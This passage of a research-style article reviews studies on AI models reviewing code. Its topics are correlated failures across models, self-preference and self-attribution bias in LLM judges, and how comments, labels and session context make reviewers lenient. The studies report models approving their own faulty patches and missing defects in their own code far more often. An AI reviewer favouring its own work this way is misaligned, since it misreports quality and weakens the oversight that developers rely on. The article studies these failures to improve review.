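Correlation was higher on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, where the average co-failure z-score was 3.39, compared with 2.04 on ordinary tests. Part of this difference is probably an artefact, because the z-score grows with the number of tests, and each problem had ten ordinary tests but about twenty edge cases. With the same degree of overlap, the extra tests alone would have raised the score to about 3.0. The gap between same-model and different-model pairs also grew, from 0.36 to 0.78, which is more than the extra tests would explain. This suggests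 that the failures of programs from the same model overlap even more on edge cases.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 partly correct programs from fifteen problems to find out why they failed. One problem was to determine how values on a grid were connected. The 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same underlying error of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Just two models wrote half of the 34 programs. In another problem, many programs ran out of time on large inputs because they repeated an operation step by step where a single calculation would have been enough. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models avoided it.

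Measures based on which tests fail can therefore understate how much two models have in common. A reviewer model that also treats the size of the grid as determining the answer is likely to accept most of the 34 programs, regardless of which tests they fail.

The choice of models limits how far these figures apply to current tools. Six of the twelve have 16 billion parameters or fewer, and the set includes Claude 3 Haiku, released in 2024. The stronger models include DeepSeek-v3.2, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1-mini, none of which is close to the best models of October 2026. The researchers say they left out the largest systems, partly because of cost. The missile-interceptor experiment uses newer models, but it covers only one task.

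Pairing models also did not improve on the strongest model alone. The best pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, had a reliability of 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. In a vote, a weaker model can overrule a correct answer. A reviewer can do similar harm if its false alarms lead the author to change correct code.

### How much a shared developer adds

Neither programming study isolates the effect of using two models from one developer. Kim and colleagues isolated it for multiple-choice questions, using answers from 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. They used regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant, to explain how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

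When two models of average accuracy from different companies both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Coming from the same company added 2.2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face data, the baseline was about 40%, a shared company added 6.6 points, and a shared base architecture added another 7.6. In a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, the effect of a shared company was small and not statistically significant.

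On Helm, accuracy had a larger effect than developer on how often two models agreed on wrong answers. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their expected agreement rose by about 13.5 points, compared with 5 points on the Hugging Face data. Both datasets use exam questions rather than programs, but the results suggest that replacing a same-family reviewer with an equally capable one from another vendor may remove only a small part of the overlap in mistakes.

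A company's name also does not reliably show where a model came from. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A buyer who paired them as author and reviewer because they came from different vendors would have gained almost nothing on those questions.

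### Do errors converge as models improve?

Goel and colleagues examined more directly how accuracy relates to similarity. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. They measured similarity with CAPA, which adjusts for accuracy. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, both overall and within individual subject categories.

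In the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, by contrast, the stronger models had less in common with other models, and the most correlated pairs were weak ones. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest score, 0.80, and a vote between their programs achieved 0.59 of the gain that independence would have allowed. Programs from the same strong model still often failed together.

One possible explanation is that the studies paired models differently. Goel and colleagues compared strong models with each other, while most of the partners available to a strong model in the programming study were much weaker. Strong models could resemble one another and still differ from weak ones. The programming results partly support this, because pairs of strong models were very reliable but gained only moderately from voting.

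The z-score also tends to make a strong and a weak model look more different than they are. Suppose two weak programs fail the same five of a problem's ten tests, which gives them a z-score of 3. A stronger program fails only one test, which is among those five. Its z-score with either weak program is only 1, even though both weak programs fail that test too. If the strong program were the author's work and the reviewer had the weak programs' faults, the reviewer would share all of the author's faults.

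The measure used by Kim and colleagues can give the opposite impression because it includes only questions that both models get wrong. For example, an exam might have 50 questions with a trap that every model falls into. Two weak models get these wrong, along with 90 others where they each choose among three wrong options at random. They give the same wrong answer on about 80 of these 140 questions, or 57%. Two strong models both get the same 50 wrong but only 9 others, so they give the same wrong answer on about 53 of 59, or 90%. The strong models score higher on this measure even though they are both wrong on fewer than half as many questions.

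The tasks also differ. Models that answer a multiple-choice question wrongly must choose from the same few options, while a program can be wrong in many more ways. The programming study also excluded problems that most models solved, and it covered only a handful of strong models, while the exam studies covered hundreds. The exam studies provide broader evidence of convergence, but the programming study is closer to the work coding agents do.

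If the exam pattern carries over to code, better models could make review less informative while making software safer. Suppose an author model produces 100 defective changes per 1,000 and the reviewer misses 30% of them, so 30 get through. A stronger author produces only 40, but because most of these are errors that other strong models would also make, the reviewer misses half. Only 20 get through, but each approval is weaker evidence that the change is sound.

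### Why separate authors make the same mistake

Some of the overlap must come from the tasks themselves, since people working separately also produced it. When Knight and Leveson asked their students which parts of the program had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures back to the code. Sometimes several programmers had made equivalent logical errors in the same part of the program. Other errors looked unrelated but caused failures on the same inputs, because certain special cases are awkward for several parts of the solution. For example, three points that lie almost in a line can cause trouble when calculating either angles or circles.

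The overlap between models' mistakes cannot all be due to some problems being harder for everyone. If it were, three programs from one model would gain as much from voting as three from different models, but they gain less. In the earlier comparison, human and model-written programs also often struggled with different test cases. On exam questions, Goel and colleagues found that models became only slightly more similar as questions got harder, and concluded that difficulty did not explain why stronger models were more alike.

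Shared training data may be a second cause. Developers train their models on much of the same public code and text, so models from different companies could learn to make the same mistakes. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similarity was stronger in models further trained to follow instructions, and that an unusual network design might not be enough to make a model's errors more distinctive. Both findings suggest that training matters more than architecture, but neither shows which data is responsible.

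Memorised solutions are a less likely explanation. Nogueira and colleagues used problems from 2021 or earlier, which may have appeared in the models' training data, but they measured correlation only among programs that failed at least one test. A program copied from a correct solution would normally pass. The models could still share habits that stop short of copying. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) classified 86,726 compilation and runtime errors in code from seven models. All seven made elementary mistakes such as using undeclared variables, and their code often lacked basic input checks. A compiler would catch an undeclared variable, but a missing input check can pass unnoticed through compilation, testing and review. The paper did not measure whether the models left out the same checks in the same programs.

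A third possible explanation is that the specification is ambiguous. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the agents' errors to weaknesses in the specification, and this fits one case well. Two of the conditions involve angles, and the text doesn't say whether a program should measure the angle inside the three points or the one outside. The choice matters for the rounded comparisons that the specification requires, though not in exact arithmetic, and the programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro measured a different angle from the reference program. Ambiguity is less likely to explain the circle error, because whether three points fit inside a circle has only one answer, and the agents that used the circumcircle got it wrong.

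Knight and Leveson similarly attributed none of their students' common faults to ambiguity in the specification, which they had already revised after an earlier experiment revealed unclear passages. Failures were also correlated on the contest problems, which Nogueira and colleagues had chosen partly because each has a precise statement and a single correct behaviour. Shared failures can therefore occur without ambiguity. Shape of Code notes that people often suggest a common specification as a source of common mistakes, but says its author knows of no published study that tests the idea.

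Everyday programming tasks are usually much vaguer than contest problems. For example, a request to retry a payment when the service does not respond leaves out what to do if the service has already charged the customer. The model writing the code has to assume an answer. The reviewer usually works from the same request, so even a model from another vendor has to guess what the developer meant, and it is likely to make the same obvious guess.

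## Do models favour their own code when they judge it?

A reviewer that runs on the same model as the author may share the author's mistakes, and it might also be lenient towards code it would have written itself. Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good outputs from others. Researchers have mostly studied it in language models that score answers or choose the better of two. It is hard to measure because researchers have to establish that the outputs are equally good. A judge that picks its own answer in 70 of 100 comparisons may be biased, or its answers may be better.

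Suppose a model compares its own retry code for the checkout page with another model's and prefers its own. If only its own code passes a sound test suite, the preference is correct. If both programs pass, the model may simply favour its usual naming and layout, which does customers no harm. If only the other program passes, the model has wrongly favoured its own code, and a bug that charges customers twice goes live. The model's verdict is the same in all three cases, but test results can distinguish them because they don't depend on style. A second opinion from a person or another model may not settle the matter, because style can sway them too.

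The tests have to be good enough, though. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, checked 230 Java problems from a public collection before using them. For 20 problems, the reference solution failed its own tests. For another 26, a function that did nothing or only returned a default value passed the tests. The researchers discarded all 46 problems.

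### When the preference is justified

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had eleven models compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The tasks were maths problems, factual questions and MBPP+, a collection of short Python exercises with strict tests. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order swapped, to cancel out any preference for the answer shown first. The researchers then looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

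Models that wrote better code tended to be better judges of code, with a correlation of 0.90. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own program, it was right 85% of the time, averaged over the seven rivals. But when its own program was the faulty one, it still preferred that program 63% of the time.

These figures are compatible because a strong model's program is rarely the incorrect one in a pair. If its program is the correct one in 90 of 100 pairs, and it votes for itself in 70 of those and in 6 of the other 10, then 70 of its 76 votes for itself (92%) are justified, even though it votes for its own code 60% of the time when that code is wrong. The justified share also depends on which model it is compared with. Only 40% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for its own code were justified against GPT-4o, a stronger rival than most of the others.

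In code review, the 63% is the more relevant figure, because a wrong approval requires a defective change.

### How much of the error is favouritism

A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because the problem is too hard for it. If it couldn't solve the problem, it may not recognise the solution either, and a judge that guesses between two answers will pick its own half the time. Each of the eleven models preferred its own faulty code between 40% and 68% of the time on average. Judges could also declare a tie, which makes it hard to calculate exactly what rate guessing would produce, but rates like these are weak evidence of favouritism.

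Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control for question difficulty. They measured how likely a judge was to pick its own wrong answer over a correct one, then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured again. Since the question is equally hard both times, any favouritism should show up as a difference between the two probabilities.

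The researchers repeated four earlier studies with this correction, using 16 models and nine datasets, including Python exercises. About half of the reported effects lost statistical significance, and 44% of the experiments showed no self-preference or the opposite. On a reading-comprehension test, Llama 4 Scout voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 35.3%, but only 6.5 percentage points of that remained after the correction. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figure fell from 30.0% to −6.5 points, which means it favoured its own wrong answers less than other models'. The bias shrank a great deal but did not disappear, and Gemma-2-9B still had a surplus of 22.9 points on open-ended instructions.

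A defect missed through confusion does as much damage as one missed through favouritism, so the correction doesn't make same-model review any safer. It does affect the choice of remedy, because disguising the author's style might help against favouritism, while confusion calls for a more capable reviewer or more information.

### Measuring the bias without tests

Many tasks have no test suite, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the combined verdict of three other models, called gold judges. Its DBG score is the share of comparisons a model awards to itself minus the share the gold judges award to it. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, awarded itself 52.3% of its comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B. The gold judges awarded it 54.5%, so its DBG score was −2.2 points, meaning that it had underrated itself by their standard. Llama awarded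 Qwen only 50.0%, so comparing the two models' verdicts alone would have suggested that Qwen favoured itself.

The scores were generally lower for larger models, falling from 41.7 points for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 2.1 for one with 14 billion. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that stronger models were more likely to favour their own wrong answers on maths and factual questions. Both findings can be true, because the DBG score averages over all answers and stronger models give fewer wrong ones. The score also treats the verdicts of three gold-judge models as a stand-in for the correct ones. The gold judges agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons, and any bias the three share would affect the score.

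Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead compared answers that two outside models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. They counted how often a judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a given answer when both came from other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat showed the strongest self-preference, choosing its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer only 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no clear preference. Self-preference therefore varies by model, and a team can't assume that its reviewer has it. Only three of the 100 prompts involved writing code.

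### Recognition, familiarity and family

An early explanation for self-preference was that models recognise their own writing. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models could pick out their own news summaries to some extent, and that the better a model was at this, the more it preferred them. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, also found a link between recognition and preference. These correlations do not show that recognition causes the preference, since some feature of the text could produce both.

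One possible explanation for self-preference is that models favour predictable text, including their own. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. If the model gives each successive word a one-in-four chance, the perplexity is 4, and less likely words raise it. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity because the model built it from words to which it gave a high probability. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri reported in 2024 that model judges rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did, whether or not the judge had written it.

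A reviewer that treats predictability as a sign of quality would be too lenient on some faulty code, whether a person, the same model or another vendor's model wrote it. For example, a loop that retries a payment after a timeout can charge the customer twice, but it is probably very predictable because public code contains so many loops like it.

If models favour output that is familiar to them, they should also favour output from related models, and there is some evidence that they do. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) adjusted for answer quality and found that Claude and GPT judges tended to score other models in their own family more highly, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, comparable to a score difference of 0.02, but the models' scores were so close that this could change their ranking. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a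 study of medical answers, found that judges favoured answers from other models in their family about as much as their own. If that holds for code, switching to a newer or smaller model from the same developer would do little to reduce this leniency.

### What reduces the preference

Hiding the author's name from the judge does little to prevent this bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* reports that, contrary to its hypothesis, the bias fell slightly, by about 8%, when judges knew which model had written each answer. This bias is distinct from self-attribution bias, in which the conversation presents the work as the judge's own.

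Changing the text has worked better. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite all the answers in the same style, Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. They did not try this on code. A formatter could standardise the layout of code, but the choice of algorithm would be as recognisable as before.

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning reduces a model's bias towards its own answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B backed its own wrong maths answers 57% of the time when it had to answer immediately, and 19% when it could reason first. But Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence of a benefit after correcting for difficulty, and Yang and colleagues found that reasoning sometimes made the bias slightly worse. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not reduce the bias on a test of following instructions. The most likely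 explanation is that reasoning makes a judge more accurate on all answers, including those from other models. That would still be useful in a reviewer, but it would not make the reviewer impartial.

Yang and colleagues had more success when they broke the judgement into parts. Their judges compared two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority decided. This cut self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models. But clear criteria are not enough by themselves, because Pombal and colleagues found self-preference even when a program could check every criterion. In their study, a majority vote among judges from five families reduced the bias but did not remove it. The benefit came mainly from including accurate judges, and less from mixing families.

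### Verdicts on Java and Python functions

Crupi and colleagues studied code directly. Eight models wrote functions for 184 Java and 190 Python problems: three sizes each of DeepSeek Coder and CodeLlama, plus GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. Each model then judged all the functions, including its own and the human-written reference solutions, seeing one at a time together with a description of the task. The researchers compared the verdicts with the test results using a bias coefficient:

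bias coefficient = (functions accepted − functions that pass the tests) / functions judged

For example, a judge might review ten functions, of which six pass the tests and four fail. If it accepts five of the six that pass and three of the four that fail, it accepts eight in total. Its coefficient is then (8 − 6) / 10 = 0.2, so it is too generous. The coefficient also equals its three misses (failing functions it accepted) minus its one false alarm (a passing function it rejected), divided by ten.

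The two kinds of error offset each other, so the coefficient can't be used as a miss rate. A judge that accepts all six sound functions and two of the faulty ones also scores 0.2, although it misses half of the defects rather than three-quarters. In a more extreme case from Crupi and colleagues, five functions pass, five fail and the judge gets all ten wrong, which gives a coefficient of zero.

The table shows the Java results for the five most reliable judges. The middle column is a simple average over the other seven models' code.

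| Judge | Its own code | Other models' code | Human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.41 | 0.26 | −0.47 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.13 | 0.08 | −0.72 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 0.37 | 0.45 | −0.27 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 0.26 | 0.34 | −0.42 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 0.24 | 0.31 | −0.36 |

All five judged model-written code too favourably, but only GPT-4-turbo clearly favoured its own. CodeLlama 34B, CodeLlama 13B and DeepSeek Coder 33B each had a lower coefficient on their own code than on any other model's. The researchers report that the Python results followed the same pattern.

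GPT-4-turbo's coefficient of 0.41 means that it wrote and then approved at least 41 faulty functions for every 100 it wrote. The other four judges averaged 0.29 on its code and 0.29 on code by other models, so its code was not unusually misleading. The extra leniency therefore comes from GPT-4-turbo judging its own code. Its next-highest coefficient, 0.35, was for code by GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from the same family.

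Crupi and colleagues call GPT-4-turbo's self-bias minimal because the effect size was negligible. For yes-or-no verdicts, their effect size is the difference between two approval rates, and they count any difference below 14.8 percentage points as negligible. A reviewer could therefore approve its own model's code ten percentage points more often and still count as having negligible bias, though a team using that reviewer might consider the gap important.

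Much of the apparent prejudice against people in the human column comes from the study's design. The researchers kept only problems whose human solution passed the tests, so a judge could wrongly reject human code but never wrongly accept it. A judge's coefficient on human code can therefore only be zero or negative, and its size is just the false-alarm rate. GPT-4-turbo wrongly rejected 47% of the human solutions but only 28% of all correct Java functions, human ones included, so it must have rejected correct code from models less often. Even this gap may not be prejudice, because the human solutions cover every problem, including hard ones that the models may have failed to solve. The researchers suggest that human code looks less natural to a model, which would fit the familiarity explanation, but their comparison can't confirm it.

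In the same study, GPT-4-turbo accepted half of the faulty Java functions, all of which were written by models. But when a tool inserted bugs into correct functions that both GPT models had accepted, each model rejected at least 88% of the altered versions. Some of those rejections were probably luck, since GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the Java functions after a harmless rewrite. Even so, models seem to find the defects that models write much harder to spot than the ones a tool inserts, so tests with planted bugs may overstate how well a reviewer checks AI-written code.

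### One patch and no rival

Most of the evidence for self-preference comes from tests where a model chooses between two answers, whereas a code reviewer normally sees one patch. Pombal and colleagues compared these formats on the instruction-following test and found much more self-preference when judges chose between two answers than when they assessed one at a time. A judge forced to choose between equally good answers can decide by taste. In review, a preference for familiar code matters only if it leads the reviewer to overlook a defect or stop looking too soon.

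Review can also be harder when there is no second program for comparison. In the experiment by Chen, Wei and colleagues, the judges could compare their own faulty program with a correct one, and many still favoured their own. A reviewer given a single patch has no sign that another approach gives a different result.

Pombal and colleagues also tested judges on single programs. Twelve models wrote solutions to 177 contest problems with 5,685 tests in total, and each model then judged whether each program would pass each test. A judge's miss rate is how often it marked a failed test as passed. The researchers divided each judge's miss rate on its own programs by its average miss rate on programs by models from unrelated families. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The table shows seven of the twelve judges.

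| Judge | Correct verdicts | Ratio of miss rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 1.71 (1.57–1.85) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) |

Eight of the twelve judges had a ratio clearly above 1, and the results were similar when judges reviewed code from other models in their family. GPT-5's miss rate was about twenty times as high on its own programs as on those by unrelated models.

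But a ratio of 20 can arise without favouritism. Suppose a strong author fails only 40 very hard tests, and the reviewer misses 20 of those failures. A weak author fails the same 40 tests and 760 easy ones, and the reviewer misses the same 20 hard failures and none of the easy ones. The reviewer's miss rates are 50% for the strong author and 2.5% for the weak one, a ratio of 20, although it treated both identically on every test. Pombal and colleagues write that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty, but the ratios in the table pool each author's failures without matching them by test. Separating favouritism from difficulty would require checking how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 misses the failures in GPT-5's programs.

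Claude Sonnet 4.5's results suggest that a model can be worse at reviewing its own code even if it does not prefer its own writing. In the comparison of equally good answers it strongly favoured other models, yet here it missed failures in its own code 1.78 times as often as in unrelated code. The two tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion.

GPT-5's verdicts were correct 97% of the time, but they covered programs from twelve models, most of them weaker, so that figure is a poor guide to how well it would review its own code. The ratio doesn't give its miss rate on its own code either, since a ratio of 20 could mean a rise from 0.5% to 10% or from 2.5% to 50%.

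The researchers also told the judges in this experiment which test to consider, help that a reviewer seldom gets. A judge might be asked, for example, whether the checkout code charges once when the payment succeeds but the reply is lost. A reviewer of the pull request would have to think of that case unprompted, and the experiment did not measure whether a model is worse at doing this for its own code.

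## What the reviewer is shown: the author's conversation, reasons and comments

A reviewer running on any model can lose its independence because of what it reads. In the checkout example, even another vendor's model might accept the retry loop after reading the author's claim that no reply from the payment service means no payment.

### Rating a patch in the session that wrote it

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the model's own, so the same patch can reach it as text from the user or as its own earlier answer. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference changes a model's verdict, using ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to judge the same output more leniently when the conversation presents it as its own. Style, which might explain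 self-preference, can't explain this bias, because the model rates identical code each time.

For the test of correctness, the researchers used SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues with test suites, and chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve. A model wrote a patch for each issue, and the test suite established whether the patch worked. The model then rated the patch's correctness on a ten-point scale. The researchers compared three formats:

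- **New context:** the patch arrives in a user's turn, in a conversation that contains nothing else from the author.
- **Same turn:** the model writes the patch and rates it in a single response.
- **Previous turn:** the patch stands in the conversation as the model's earlier answer, and the user then asks for a rating.

They used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, counting ties as half. Random ratings give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If three working patches receive 10, 8 and 6 and two failing ones receive 7 and 3, the working patch has the higher rating in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Adding the same amount to every rating would not change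 the AUROC. If only the failing patches gain two points, the working patch has the higher rating in four of the six pairs, and the AUROC falls to 0.67.

When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new context, the AUROC was 0.99, meaning that it ranked a failing patch above a working one in about 1 pair in 100. The AUROC fell to 0.92 (about 8 pairs in 100) when the patch was its answer in the previous turn, and to 0.89 (about 11 in 100) when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. Ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, so GPT-5 was most lenient on the patches a reviewer most needs to object to. Khullar and colleagues found similar leniency when models judged whether patches were safe to merge.

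The three AUROC values are for one model rather than an average of all ten. All ten models showed the bias in at least one task, but not in every task. The experiments were also simple, because the model wrote each patch in one step. A coding agent may work for hours and build up a long record of decisions before anyone asks for a review. The researchers did not test such sessions, so the effect there could be larger or smaller.

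Letting Claude Sonnet 4 do more hidden reasoning before it answered did not consistently reduce the bias. The bias did weaken in some cases with long reasoning, and the researchers suggest this is because the extra text makes the exchange look less like the model's own original output.

### Why fixed examples make the reviewer look better

The patch's position in the conversation did not produce the full effect by itself. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, presented as its own previous turn, the AUROC was 0.99. Across combinations of models, ratings rose most when the model had actually written the patch it was rating. Khullar and colleagues conclude that models in some way recognise their own answers.

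Testing a reviewer before relying on it can give misleading results. The usual test counts the reviewer's errors on a fixed set of good and bad patches. Most of those patches will come from people or other models, and on them a same-session review can look as accurate as a fresh one.

Suppose a team tests its agent's self-review on 100 faulty patches from other sources. Three of them score 7 or more, so the team sets the approval threshold at 7 and expects a miss rate of 3%. Another 12 score 5 or 6. If the agent scores its own faulty patches two points higher than equally faulty ones from elsewhere, patches like those 12 would also pass, and the miss rate in use would be 15%, which the team could not have seen from its test.

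A team can test this more soundly by having the agent write new patches, running an independent test suite on them, and counting how many failing patches the agent approves when it reviews them in the format the team will use. Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the material into a new context, but teams can save money by asking a follow-up question in the same session, which can reuse stored computation.

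### Errors that a model corrects only for others

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) reports a related experiment on arithmetic and mathematical reasoning, in which the same error was placed either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. In the simplest case, the question is 1 + 1 and the wrong answer is 3. A model will typically correct that answer when it is in the user's message, but may stop without correcting it when it is in the model's own turn.

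He calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and calculates it as:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

A model that reaches the right answer 28% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open-source models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%. So far, "blind spot" has meant a defect the model can't recognise at all, however it is presented. Here it means errors the model can detect when they come from someone else.

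The models in this test were not asked to check anything and continued from the error, so the figure measures how often they correct themselves unprompted, which is less than a reviewer has to do. This may also explain why the gap was so large even though the errors were planted rather than the models' own, while the bias in patch ratings mostly disappeared when models rated other models' code.

Tsui attributes the gap to training, because the example answers used to train ordinary chat models almost never show someone making a mistake and then correcting it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89.3%, and reasoning models, whose training data is full of such corrections, had a small gap or none. This is compatible with the finding that more reasoning failed to cure self-attribution bias, since a model can learn to backtrack while working out an answer and still grade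 the finished answer too generously.

The result was much less encouraging for errors that models had made themselves. When Tsui moved these errors into the user's turn, so that they appeared to be someone else's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. He treats this range as a minimum for the share that the models had the knowledge to catch. The rest may be errors that they could not have corrected wherever they appeared in the conversation.

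*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that asking a model to reconsider its answer can make the answer worse. Models answered a question, reviewed their answer, and then answered again using the review. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 changed more correct answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones. In code review, a correct draft that the reviewer's changes make incorrect is called a regression.

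Huang and colleagues found that earlier experiments reporting gains from self-correction had used the known correct answers to decide when to stop. Under that procedure, GPT-4's score rose from 95.5% to 97.5%, because answers that were already right were never changed. The models are now several generations old, and the experiment didn't test review in a fresh context, so it can't separate the influence of the conversation from an inability to judge the answer.

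### Comments travel with the code

Reviewing in a new session removes the author's conversation, but comments in the code remain in the diff. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested how much comments influence model judges. They took correct and incorrect human solutions to contest problems in five programming languages, removed the existing comments and inserted new ones.

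Comments declaring the code correct made the judges more lenient. With such a comment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 35% of the incorrect Python programs, up from 19%, and 83% of the correct ones, up from 64%. Because the test contained equal numbers of both, the model's overall accuracy rose slightly, from about 72% to 74%, so tracking accuracy alone would have hidden the near doubling of its miss rate.

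Claims that an expert had written the code had a weaker and less consistent effect. Comments that misdescribed the task instead led judges to reject more correct programs. GPT-4o rejected 15% of correct Python programs in their original version and about 40% with such a comment. Having the judges write test cases before scoring the code did not remove these effects.

Moon and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025 and inserted the comments artificially. They did not test explanations that a model writes in good faith about its own code, which are the usual kind in an agent's pull request. Such an explanation could persuade a reviewer more than a bare claim of correctness, because it gives a reason. For example, the comment "No response, so the charge did not go through" sounds like a fact about the payment service, and the reviewer may have no documentation to check it against.

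A tool could delete comments before the review, but some record real constraints, such as a limit on how often a payment service accepts requests. Without that comment, a reviewer might report a deliberate delay as a defect. One compromise is to review the code without its comments first and then check each comment against what the code does.

### Does it matter who the reviewer thinks wrote the code?

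Stated authorship affected patch ratings much less than the patch's position in the conversation did. Khullar and colleagues presented identical patches in a new context and varied only whether the prompt named the model itself as the author, named another model, or named no author. Each model's average ratings across the three versions usually stayed within about half a point of each other on the ten-point scale.

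Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Ten models each selected ingredients for a story from a fixed list, then rated the selections on a seven-point scale. Every model gave higher ratings to selections labelled as its own (about 4.9 on average) than to those labelled as another model's (about 4.5). The actual source of the selection made no difference.

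The two effects are similar in size relative to their scales. A difference of 0.4 points is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, and half a point is 5% of a range of ten. One paper calls its effect a bias, while the other calls its effect weak because a patch's position in the conversation mattered far more. Story ingredients also have no right answer, so a label can sway the judge more easily than it could with code that can be tested.

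Current models do not consistently favour their own developer's name, either. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon rate four documents he had written, and changed only the author named in the filename. The average effects were mostly 0.1 to 0.2 points out of ten, but they varied by document. Claude rated one text 0.75 points higher when the filename credited Claude instead of a rival, and another 0.56 points lower. A second experiment, which used texts written by models, did find some preference for the judge's own family.

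Some of these effects may come from a name's reputation. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), models generally judged texts more favorably when they were labeled as Claude's and less favorably when labeled as Gemini's, even when the label was false. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) reports that labels also influenced 447 software engineers, whose judgments of both code and author changed with the author's stated seniority but not with disclosure of AI use.

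All of these studies measured ratings, but a reviewer could give a slightly higher score and still report the same defects. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) measured detection directly. Two models reviewed research papers with planted errors. The authors' identities were either hidden or replaced by prestigious or obscure affiliations. The affiliations changed neither the scores nor the share of errors found. The main problem was that the models found only 12.1% of the errors under ordinary instructions. Hiding the author's name from a code reviewer is easy and does no harm, but it is unlikely to improve detection much.

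### What to pass on

A reviewer needs the user's requirements to notice that the author solved the wrong problem. Showing it only the diff would be the safest way to keep out the author's influence, but it could then judge only whether the code makes sense on its own terms. If the user asked for retries on the checkout page and the agent added them to the refunds page, the diff may look sound. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) notes that the quality of a review depends partly on how the reviewer interprets the requirements.

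*Models should verify each other*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, proposes giving the reviewer the acceptance criteria, a recorded copy of the diff, and read-only access to the project, but not the transcript or the author's diagnosis. The slides warn that a reviewer who sees the diagnosis starts from the author's conclusion and adjusts too little. They also give the reviewer a separate category, "premise", for reporting that the goal or an assumption behind it is wrong. The slides are teaching material with no measurements behind them, but the evidence on comments and self-rating supports their advice.

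The table extends that division to other material a reviewer might receive.

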